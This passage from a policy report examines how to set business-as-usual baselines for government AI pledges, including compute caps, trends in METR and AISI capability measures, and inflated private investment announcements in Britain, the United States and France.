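The break-even rate also depends on the dates used. Epoch AI dates a model by its public release, but the pledge concerns training, which ends earlier. If xAI finished training Grok 4 three months before release, the trend has 2.73 years to run and the break-even rate is 3.0. Moving the deadline to the end of 2028 lowers the rate to about 2.4, so the cap would bind at every growth rate in the table. With a deadline at the end of 2026, the cap would bind only if compute grew more than 7.5 times a year. Even on the central trend,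 the largest run would not pass 10²⁸ until about May 2027. A reviewer in 2026 would therefore find that the pledge had constrained nobody yet, but could not conclude that it never would.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the compute of the largest training run from spending on the computing cluster, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, these grow by factors of about 3, 1.3 and 1.13 a year. Their product is 4.4, close to the 4.6 that Epoch AI states for the scenario as a whole. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at 4.6 times a year gives 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. But the first model above 10²⁸ FLOP appears only in 2028 in the median scenario, compared with 2027 in an "aggressive" scenario and 2029 in a "conservative" one.

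The difference probably comes from the starting level. If training compute grows 4.6 times a year, the largest run in July 2025 would have to be below about 2.3 × 10²⁶, less than half of Grok 4, for the first crossing to fall in 2028. A smooth projection will run below the models that set records, which are the ones a cap on every run affects most. An analyst would conclude that this pledge requires no cut if they relied on the median scenario, but a deep one if they started from Grok 4, so the result depends on whether Grok 4 was ahead of the trend or part of it. Epoch AI lists as a limitation that the scenarios leave out any effect of regulation on the number of large models, but this is useful for a baseline because it keeps out the effect of the pledge.

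Some pledges impose requirements on large models without banning them, such as outside testing of every model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The baseline for such a pledge is the number of models expected to exceed the threshold, which grows quickly because a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier each year. Epoch AI's three scenarios project 61, 235 and 528 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP worldwide by 2030. A single government would have to estimate its own share.

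### Missing data and physical limits

The trend since 2020 is based mostly on data up to early 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that there is little data after that on closed models, which developers offer as a service without publishing their weights. In September 2026, fourteen months after its release, Grok 4 still had the largest training run with a published compute estimate. If growth had continued at 5 times a year, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, ten times the estimate for Grok 4, but public information can't confirm or rule out such a run.

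Test scores cannot fill in the missing data on training compute for most leading models. Most of these are now reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI does not use test scores to estimate their training compute, because the relationship between scores and compute may be different for these models.

An analyst can instead look at how much computing power each developer has. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from these figures that OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold in each of the two years, faster than its electricity use because newer chips do more with the same electricity. If OpenAI's largest training run grew as fast, that would support a growth rate of about fourfold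 a year.

The largest training runs may not have grown in line with the number of chips developers have, because a developer can quadruple its chips and leave its largest run unchanged. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to run products for its users, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments, not final training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI researcher said that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, which he considered irresponsible.

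The length of training runs also limits training compute. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. A developer that trains for too long is stuck with old methods and chips while its rivals start later with better ones. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that on current trends developers will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

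If runs stop getting longer, compute grows more slowly unless developers add chips faster. Dividing 5 by 1.4 leaves growth of about 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI also estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of all scaling since 2018, and taking a third off the logarithm of the growth rate leaves about 2.9. The break-even rate lies between these two figures. If growth slows in May 2027, when the largest run on the central trend has just reached 10²⁸, the baseline for the end of the year drops from 2.7 × 10²⁸ to about 2 × 10²⁸, and the cap still binds. If the slowdown began in August 2025, the baseline would be about 1.2 × 10²⁸ at the faster rate and about 7 × 10²⁷ at the slower, so the cap would bind only at the faster rate.

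The size of existing data centres gives a rough check on these estimates. *Trends in AI* puts the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. At the speed per chip implied by the Grok 4 estimate, a developer using the whole site would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about four and a half months, but would need a year to reach 2.7 × 10²⁸, well past the nine-month limit. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 runs the size of GPT-4 each month by the end of 2027. At about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, it could complete the larger run in under six months, but it will reach this capacity only as the pledge expires. American developers will therefore probably be able to break the cap in time, but reaching 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take several sites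 working together or a site that grows faster than expected. The central trend may therefore overstate the depth of the pledge.

Chip supply matters more over a longer period. The computing power used in the largest runs has grown faster than the supply of chips because the runs have used a larger share of the chips and lasted longer. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. If their share is 20 percent and they quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry, unless capital spending more than doubles every year. Their share still has room to grow during a pledge that ends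 in 2027. But if a government justifies a cap for 2032 by assuming growth of 5 times a year, the world's chip factories probably could not supply the chips its baseline requires.

Chip sales are not a steady guide either, since their growth fell from about 6x a year in 2023 to 2.5x. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

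### Whose training run is it?

The pledge in the example covers American developers, so the trend in the world's largest runs is a fair baseline for it, but that trend is the wrong baseline for most other countries. Mistral, a French company, released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, and Epoch AI's low-precision estimate of its training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. France's largest run would have to grow about sixfold a year from that level to reach 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. At fivefold a year it would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the same pledge would not require France to cut anything, even though it requires a large cut from the United States at that growth rate.

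A firm-based baseline assigns a training run to the country where the developer has its headquarters, and a territorial baseline assigns it to the country where the data centre is. A third possible rule assigns it to the home country of the company that owns the chips. If a French developer rents chips from an American cloud company in a Norwegian data centre, the run is French by headquarters, Norwegian by location and American by ownership.

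Training runs are easiest to assign to countries by the developer's headquarters, because model databases record who developed each model. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) sorts runs this way, asking forecasters whether a US or a non-US entity will reach 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027. But a government may have little control over what its companies do abroad, and a company can move its headquarters.

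Assigning training runs to countries by location better fits a government's power over its own territory. Satellite images can show buildings but not which model a developer is training inside, and Epoch AI's database of sites covers less than half of the world's AI computing power. A developer can also split a run between countries. If it trains a model with 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, half in each of two countries, each hosts 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and both could report that they had kept to a territorial cap of 10²⁸.

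Official records of where chips go are also incomplete. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in trade figures for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A territorial baseline for China built from declared sales would miss such chips. Even so, the known Chinese sites are small. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP there would take more than five years. Unless Chinese developers link many sites or rent chips abroad, the American cap would probably not constrain them before 2028.

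Chip ownership is the worst guide to who trains which models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents one data centre, Colossus 1, from a competitor, the company behind Grok. All these firms are American, so all three rules attribute their training to the United States as long as they train there. The rules differ when a foreign developer rents from an American cloud company, because the ownership rule attributes the model to the United States even though no American firm is training it.

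If the pledge names no rule, the analyst can publish the baseline under all three, so that the government cannot wait until 2027 and then pick a rule under which it met the pledge.

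## When the trend breaks

The cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would hold training runs below business as usual only if they would otherwise keep growing at roughly their recent pace. Extrapolation fails at a trend break, a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series. Training compute has grown more steadily than model abilities, but governments may still prefer pledges about abilities, such as a promise to test any model that can do a certain kind of work unaided.

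Suppose the best score on a test has risen by 10 points a year. A new training method might lift the score by 5 points once, after which it again rises by 10 points a year, so the old trend line stays 5 points too low. Or the method might double the pace to 20 points a year, so the old line is 5 points too low after six months and 50 points too low after five years. Six months after the method appears, the analyst sees the same 5-point gap in both cases, but a five-year pledge needs a very different baseline in each.

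### How analysts detect a break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a break in four measures of what models can do:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of tests into one score.
- The 50 percent time horizon, from the research non-profit METR, is the length of software task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert needs.
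- A mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from several sets of problems, allows for the difficulty of each question.
- An index built from WeirdML V2 uses a test in which models write machine-learning code.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three consist of straight lines: a single line, two separate lines for two kinds of model, and a line that may bend once. The other five curve upwards, and the steepest, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

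Choosing the curve that fits past data best would be a mistake. A quadratic curve with no bend is a straight line, so a quadratic always fits past data at least as well as a line does, even when the bend it finds is noise. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to early data only and measured its error on later results. For ECI, it started with models released up to June 2024, then added one result at a time and refitted the curves until it reached the end of the data. It decided beforehand to rank the curves by their average error over the six months after the fitted data ended. It also dropped individual results to check whether the top-ranked curve changed.

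Two separate straight lines fit the data best for ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. One line covers reasoning models, which developers began releasing in late 2024, and the other covers all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast.

The curves were fitted without the later data, but the people who chose which curves to test already knew what had happened. By April 2026 everyone in the field knew that reasoning models had mattered, whereas an analyst writing a baseline in early 2024 would have had little reason to include a split for them. Several of the upward-bending curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not pin down a precise growth rate. Curves that nearly agree over six months can differ enormously over a five-year pledge.

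On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained them for. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a break.

Epoch AI cautions that the three measures with a break concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which suits reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts many problems and developers strengthen whatever led to success. Progress may not have sped up as much where work is harder to check. Some newer evidence supports this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.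 An analyst who needs a baseline for a pledge on, say, AI advice about weapons should not use the growth rate of coding scores.

### How far the official estimates moved

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, used a larger set of tasks. The estimated doubling time now depended heavily on which models the analyst included.

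| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In each column, growth is faster over more recent periods. The new tasks leave the trend since 2019 unchanged but show faster growth than the old tasks since 2023 and since 2024. This difference between the old and new results comes from the tasks, not from newer models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and more than doubled the number that would take a person eight hours or longer. The new set lowered the estimated horizon for the first version of GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised the one for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes. Between those two models, the horizon doubled about every 6.2 months on the old tasks and every 4.9 months on the new ones. METR considers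 the new set an improvement, but an analyst who took the old figure in 2025 and the new one in 2026 would mistake part of the effect of changing the tasks for a change in AI.

Two statistical checks affect how much to trust these figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so growth in those years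 may overstate how fast their ability was improving.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its estimates even faster. It measures how long a cyber task models can complete with 80 percent reliability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any single model from the data keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the revision did not depend on one result. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

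The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* made the eight-month doubling time public. A ministry that built a two-year baseline on it would have expected the horizon to grow eightfold, but with a doubling time of 4.7 months it grows about 34-fold. The choice of years also matters. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method on hacking tasks and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

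### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. The longest measured time horizon then was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. This was a careful use of the long-run trend, and she adjusted it in the right direction.

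In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the estimate to about 12. Two days later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Even if the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, it would grow from 12 hours in early February to about 35 by the end of December. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 77. Cotra now guessed that it would be more than 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it.

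Cotra also doubted that time horizons would keep their meaning as a measure. A team can usefully split most projects that would take one person a year, but not a one-hour debugging job. An agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might therefore work through much larger projects piece by piece, and its measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching change in its abilities. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since breaking a big project into clean pieces is itself a long task.

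Still, it was unclear whether Opus 4.6 had started a new trend, and the same question arose two months later with Mythos Preview, which made about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own capability index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* weighs four explanations, which imply different baselines. If the result was a fluke, the old trend line still holds. If Anthropic had made an unusually large training run, capability has jumped but growth should slow again afterwards. If models had learned general skills of planning and correcting errors, or if AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, growth has sped up and may keep accelerating. Todd thought the fluke and the large run were the most plausible. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, but he trusted an outside estimate of about 1.6 times, which would make overall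 progress only about 1.2 times as fast because research also needs computing power.

Later evidence has favoured faster growth, although outsiders cannot check most of it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important data. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's interval as 1.3 to 3 times and points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview. The steeper slope becomes hard to deny only when the unreleased models are included. An outside analyst could therefore have handled all the public data correctly and still chosen the wrong kind of break.

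The causes are also disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, a baseline should follow spending, and the faster trend should end when spending slows.

### A threshold at 40 hours

A worked example shows what these disagreements do to a pledge. In late November 2025, a government promises that for the next twelve months it will test every model with a 50 percent time horizon above 40 hours. The best model at that moment, Opus 4.5, has a horizon of 320 minutes, or about 5.3 hours. With a doubling time of *d* months, the horizon after *t* months is

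5.3 hours × 2^(*t* ÷ *d*)

| Doubling time | Horizon after a year | Horizon passes 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 17 hours | August 2027 |
| 4 months | about 43 hours | mid-November 2026 |
| 89 days | about 92 hours | August 2026 |

If horizons double every seven months, the pledge covers no models, so it commits the government to nothing. At four months, it covers perhaps one model, in the last two weeks. At 89 days, the best model crosses the threshold in August, which leaves time for any developer less than about three and a half months behind to cross it too. The pledge covers a model only if horizons double faster than about every 4.1 months, and it has depth only if some of the models it covers would otherwise have gone untested.

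The starting value is as uncertain as the growth rate. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so a year of four-month doublings could end anywhere from 23 to 97 hours. METR's correction in March 2026 also changed its figures, and a starting value 10 percent lower would bring the four-month result below 40 hours.

A harder problem is that nobody could have applied the threshold. From May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the new set. With a four-month doubling time, the best model would have left the measurable range in about June, five months before it reached the threshold. Even with a seven-month doubling time, it would have left before the end of the year. *AI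 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update with much longer tasks that METR released in November 2026, but nobody writing a pledge a year earlier could have counted on it.

The wording would also have to define an hour. Todd puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about one hour at 80 percent reliability and 14 hours at 50 percent. The 14-hour figure is close to METR's estimate before the correction. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, adds that the people METR times are new to the code, and that someone who knew it well might sometimes need a tenth of the time.

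Estimates based on real work are lower again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, less than a thirtieth of the length that benchmark trends imply. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and one firm's records are not a standard test. Still, if a government had meant its 40-hour threshold to refer to ordinary research work, no model would have been near it.

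### When compute and capability come apart

Compute thresholds avoid most of these measurement problems, because a FLOP does not change when someone adds harder tasks. But compute can substitute for capability only while the two move together, and that relationship can break too.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but was the stronger model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, which now includes a great deal of reinforcement learning, it learns to use what it has learned. Until about 2024, post-training took a small part of the total compute. If it takes 1 unit out of 100, a developer can increase it tenfold while raising the total by only 9 percent, and may get a much better model. That can't go on for long. Once post-training takes 50 of every 100 units, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by five and a half.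 A break of this kind may therefore reverse after a few years, and an analyst who extends the faster trend for a decade would repeat the original mistake in the other direction.

OpenAI has published figures that fit this account. They show perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, which reflects pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads them as showing that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from post-training and the move to reasoning. OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact. OpenAI suggests that developers use perplexity as a shared safety measure, but a limit on perplexity agreed in 2023 would have missed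 most of the progress over the next two years.

A model can also do more without further training if its user lets it compute for longer on a task, and its training compute does not reflect this gain. AISI normally allows a model 2.5 million tokens per task. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest tasks on every attempt, and without the limit it also solved the sixth every time. In simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that more would probably have improved the results further.

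A break in the trend can raise or lower the baseline for a cap on training. If developers put more of their chips into running models, the largest training run may grow more slowly than the fivefold yearly trend. If that growth had dropped to twofold in July 2026, the largest run would reach only about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2027, and the cap of 10²⁸ would require no change from developers. The models could still be more capable than the original baseline assumed. An analyst has to say whether the baseline describes compute or the abilities that made the government care about compute, because a pledge can require a large cut relative to one baseline and no cut relative to the other.

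### Rules for recalculating

An adjustable baseline can follow a break in the trend, but only if someone writes the adjustment rule before knowing which way the trend will turn. The rule has to specify the data source, the years covered, the recalculation dates and the size of error that triggers a recalculation. If it leaves the years open, a government that wants its 40-hour pledge to look demanding will choose the models since 2024, which give a doubling time of 89 days, while a critic will choose the models since 2019. The rule also has to cover changes in the test. METR ran 14 models on both its old and new tasks, so analysts can join the two series. They should require such an overlap before switching tests.

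The hardest part is choosing the trigger for abandoning the old trend. At a seven-month doubling time, Opus 4.6 should have had a horizon of about 6.8 hours, less than half of METR's February estimate. A rule that reacts whenever a new model exceeds the trend by 50 percent would have been triggered by that estimate, and also by the corrected figure of 12 hours. But the interval for Opus 4.5 reached up to 2.3 times its central estimate, so noise alone would trigger such a rule quite often. A stricter rule might wait until the old trend falls outside the 95 percent interval of a new result. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the stricter rule would have kept the old trend. Cotra gave up her forecast on softer evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and AI agents had recently written a web browser and a C compiler, which neither rule would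 have counted.

A baseline recalculated from what developers do after the pledge also includes the pledge's own effects. Suppose a country's largest run would have grown fourfold a year, but a cap holds growth to twofold. After two years, an analyst who fits a new trend to the observed runs finds twofold growth and concludes that the cap required no reduction. The slowdown might have come from the pledge, a chip shortage or a pause that developers would have made anyway, and the analyst can't tell which from the series alone. As with chip prices, a small country can avoid this problem by using world figures, but the United States cannot.

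A government loses more certainty if it words its pledge as "20 percent below business as usual", because every recalculation of the baseline changes the target it must meet. If the pledge names a fixed number, recalculation changes only how reviewers judge the pledge.

### Waiting, or counting by rank

Reviewers can instead leave the baseline unchanged until the pledge ends, then use what they have learned since to estimate what would have happened without it. By then they can see whether a strong model was a fluke. They can use this later estimate to judge the pledge's effect and keep the depth they estimated at signing. The government in the 40-hour example might have expected seven-month doublings and made a pledge that it didn't think would require anything extra. If progress then sped up and officials tested several models that nobody else would have tested, the pledge had no depth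 but did have an effect.

The delay is long, though, as Epoch AI's study came out in April 2026, about a year and a half after the first reasoning models. A two-year pledge signed when those models appeared would have had only months left by then, too little time to tighten its terms. If its target is judged late, a government also has little reason to plan well, since nobody will know until the end whether the target meant anything. And waiting yields more data only if firms release it, which Anthropic's redactions show they may not.

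A government can also avoid forecasting how capable models will be by promising to test the three most capable models released each year. The promise covers three models whether time horizons double every 7 months or every 89 days, and it does not become obsolete when the frontier moves. Analysts still need a baseline for how much testing would happen without the promise, since the developers of those models may already have them tested.

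Ranking models also has drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the measure, and an index heavy in mathematics can rank models differently from one heavy in coding. Results can also be too close to separate. METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from 117 to 480 minutes, a range that includes its central estimate for Opus 4.5, so a firm that came third could plausibly argue that it was fourth. A ranking limited to released models leaves out unreleased ones, which may be stronger. And a fixed number of tests doesn't adjust to how dangerous the models are. The government would spend money testing three models much like last year's if progress stalled, while faster progress could leave it with an untested fourth model more dangerous than anything that existed when it signed.

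Ranks work much less well for pledges of restraint. A country that promises its largest training run will never exceed the largest run abroad avoids forecasting a number, but its limit rises whenever a rival completes a larger run. If two countries both make the promise, neither can be the first to exceed the current largest run. If only one does, its developers can still match the other's runs as quickly as they like, so the pledge restricts them only to the extent that they would otherwise have led.

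## Private investment plans behind government announcements

Reviewers can check an investment pledge without a benchmark or FLOP estimate because it is stated in money. But most of the money in government announcements about AI belongs to private firms, which may have decided to spend it long before a minister announced it.

### From a capex plan to a press release

The money starts out in a firm's plans for capital expenditure, or capex, which is its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. After the first quarter of 2026, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $725 billion that year, 77 percent more than the $410 billion of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Listed companies give investors such forecasts, called guidance, and revise them during the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow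 the CAPEX*, tracked the four firms' guidance for 2026, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The base date matters here as much as it does for training compute. Suppose a government had pledged in August to generate $80 billion of extra spending by these four firms in 2026. Measured against January's guidance, the pledge would already have been met, because the firms had raised their plans by about that much by July. Higher guidance also doesn't always mean more equipment. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to rising memory chip prices.

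Guidance normally covers a firm's spending worldwide, so the firm still has to decide where to build. Ben Richardson, head of strategy at CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI, told British members of Parliament in February 2026 that CoreWeave considers the whole of Europe when deciding where to allocate its capital (Business and Trade Committee transcript, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Planning rules and the availability of power affect that decision.

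Governments usually become involved in private investment plans near the end of planning. A minister wants a large figure to announce at a summit or state visit, and the firm wants publicity and sympathetic treatment of its next planning application. Equinix (2025), a data-centre company, issued a press release on its British plans in October 2025. The release included a quotation from Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and a list of investments the company had already made in the country.

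Officials then add up the figures. In a letter of November 2025, the UK government (2025) counted £24.25 billion of private investment "committed in this last month alone". In the headline *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, the government calls such money additional, presumably because it comes on top of earlier announcements. Analysts use the word only for money that firms would not have spent without the government, and a running total of announcements does not show how much of the investment meets that definition.

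### The Guardian's investigation

In March 2026 the Guardian reported that Britain's AI investment drive was "riddled" with "phantom investments". Its main examples were CoreWeave and Nscale, a British company that builds computing clusters for AI. Other outlets, parliamentary answers and the trade press confirm much of the story and add to it.

CoreWeave had announced in 2024 that it was investing £1 billion in Britain and opening data centres there, for which it used existing buildings. Data Center Dynamics' *CoreWeave launches first two UK data center locations* reports that the first went live in October 2024 inside a Digital Realty facility in Crawley, and the second that December inside a Global Switch facility in London's Docklands. Digital Realty's two buildings in Crawley opened in 2015 and 2019. CoreWeave named both partners in its own release. But Rachel Reeves, the chancellor,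 welcomed the investment as "exactly the kind we want to see".

After the Guardian's report, a member of Parliament asked how many new data centres CoreWeave's investment had built. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), gave no number in his answer, *CoreWeave*, but said that the £1 billion had covered a European headquarters, jobs, and computing equipment at the two sites. Another member asked whether the money was for construction, equipment or leases, and Narayan replied that the government does not publish commercially sensitive details of how firms structure their investments.

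The baseline depends on what CoreWeave's £1 billion paid for. If most of it went on chips, the company brought something new to Britain, even though the buildings were old. Rent pays for a building that somebody else has already financed, so an analyst who counts both the landlord's construction costs and the tenant's rent counts the building twice. American figures have the same problem. Meta is putting up 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then lease, and Fitzgerald could not tell whether that share would appear in Meta's reported capex.

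CoreWeave's announcements are hard to add up. The company followed the £1 billion with another £750 million in October 2024, and later committed £1.5 billion to a site in Scotland. Those sums come to £3.25 billion, £750 million more than the £2.5 billion Narayan gives as the company's announced total. Either the Scottish figure includes the £750 million or the company dropped that investment.

Nscale promised to invest $2.5 billion in British data centres over three years, including a site at Loughton in Essex that it described as the country's largest sovereign AI data centre. According to Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), the Guardian found that the site was still a scaffolding yard. The company had said it had signed a contract to complete the centre by 2026. The technology ministry admitted that there was no contract for the $2.5 billion, although a press release had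 said there was. It also said it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

When Members of Parliament asked what due diligence the ministry had done before announcing Nscale's investment, Narayan (2026), in *Nscale*, referred them to the investor. A peer asked in the House of Lords how the government verifies investment claims about large AI projects. Baroness Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that most of the projects have press releases on the government's website, but did not name a verification procedure.

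The ministry rejected the phrase "phantom investments" and said that the AI sector had attracted more than £100 billion of private money since the government took office. Narayan gave a fuller defence in City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny*. He said that the figures describe a pipeline of projects and that nobody was claiming Britain already operated £68 billion worth of data centres. He pointed to working centres in Lanarkshire and to construction in the north-east of England. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a data centre to be finished within a year of its announcement, but it leaves open whether the firms would have built the same things without the government.

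The firms' replies concern their future plans. CoreWeave had told the committee a month earlier that it had made its investment decision and would stick to it. Nscale raised $2 billion from investors in the week of the Guardian's report, but by October it still had no adequate power supply at Loughton. The local grid operator had reportedly told Nscale to expect enough power only in the early to mid-2030s, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. Microsoft, the site's only customer, withdrew. Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

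An analyst should treat the two companies differently. CoreWeave installed its equipment, so the remaining question is whether Britain would have had it anyway. Loughton has no equipment yet to attribute to anyone. The Guardian was right to doubt the Loughton project, though a signed building contract would not have brought the electricity any sooner.

### Other announcements, traced back

The British government announced Nscale's plan in January 2025 as part of a £14 billion package from three firms, which it said came on top of £25 billion announced at an investment summit a few months before. Vantage Data Centres accounted for over £12 billion of the package. The Stack's *Keir Starmer wants to unleash AI on UK plc* notes that Vantage had entered the London market in 2023 with a £500 million campus and soon afterwards planned another for £250 million. Vantage was already expanding in Britain,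 so a baseline should include at least some further growth. But £12 billion is sixteen times the cost of those two projects, and the earlier plans cannot account for all of it. Vantage did not answer The Stack's questions about how it would allocate the money.

Stargate, in the United States, is a larger example. On 21 January 2025 President Trump presented it as a venture through which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment company MGX intended to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. OpenAI said building was already under way in Texas. Ten months earlier, the press had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing a supercomputer, also called Stargate, that might cost as much as $100 billion. The partners and sums had changed by the time of Trump's announcement, but the Texas site and some large OpenAI building programme belong in any baseline dated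 before it. It is much less clear how much of the remaining money belongs there, since the intention to spend $500 billion does not mean the partners had raised it.

President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI just before the Paris summit of February 2025. The largest item was a campus for which the United Arab Emirates would provide €30 to 50 billion, and the difference between those two figures is almost a fifth of the total. The Emirati money came through an agreement between two governments, so it is more likely to be additional than anything pledged by companies that had been building data centres around Paris for years. Applying a single deadweight rate (the share that would have been invested anyway) to the whole €109 billion would hide this difference.

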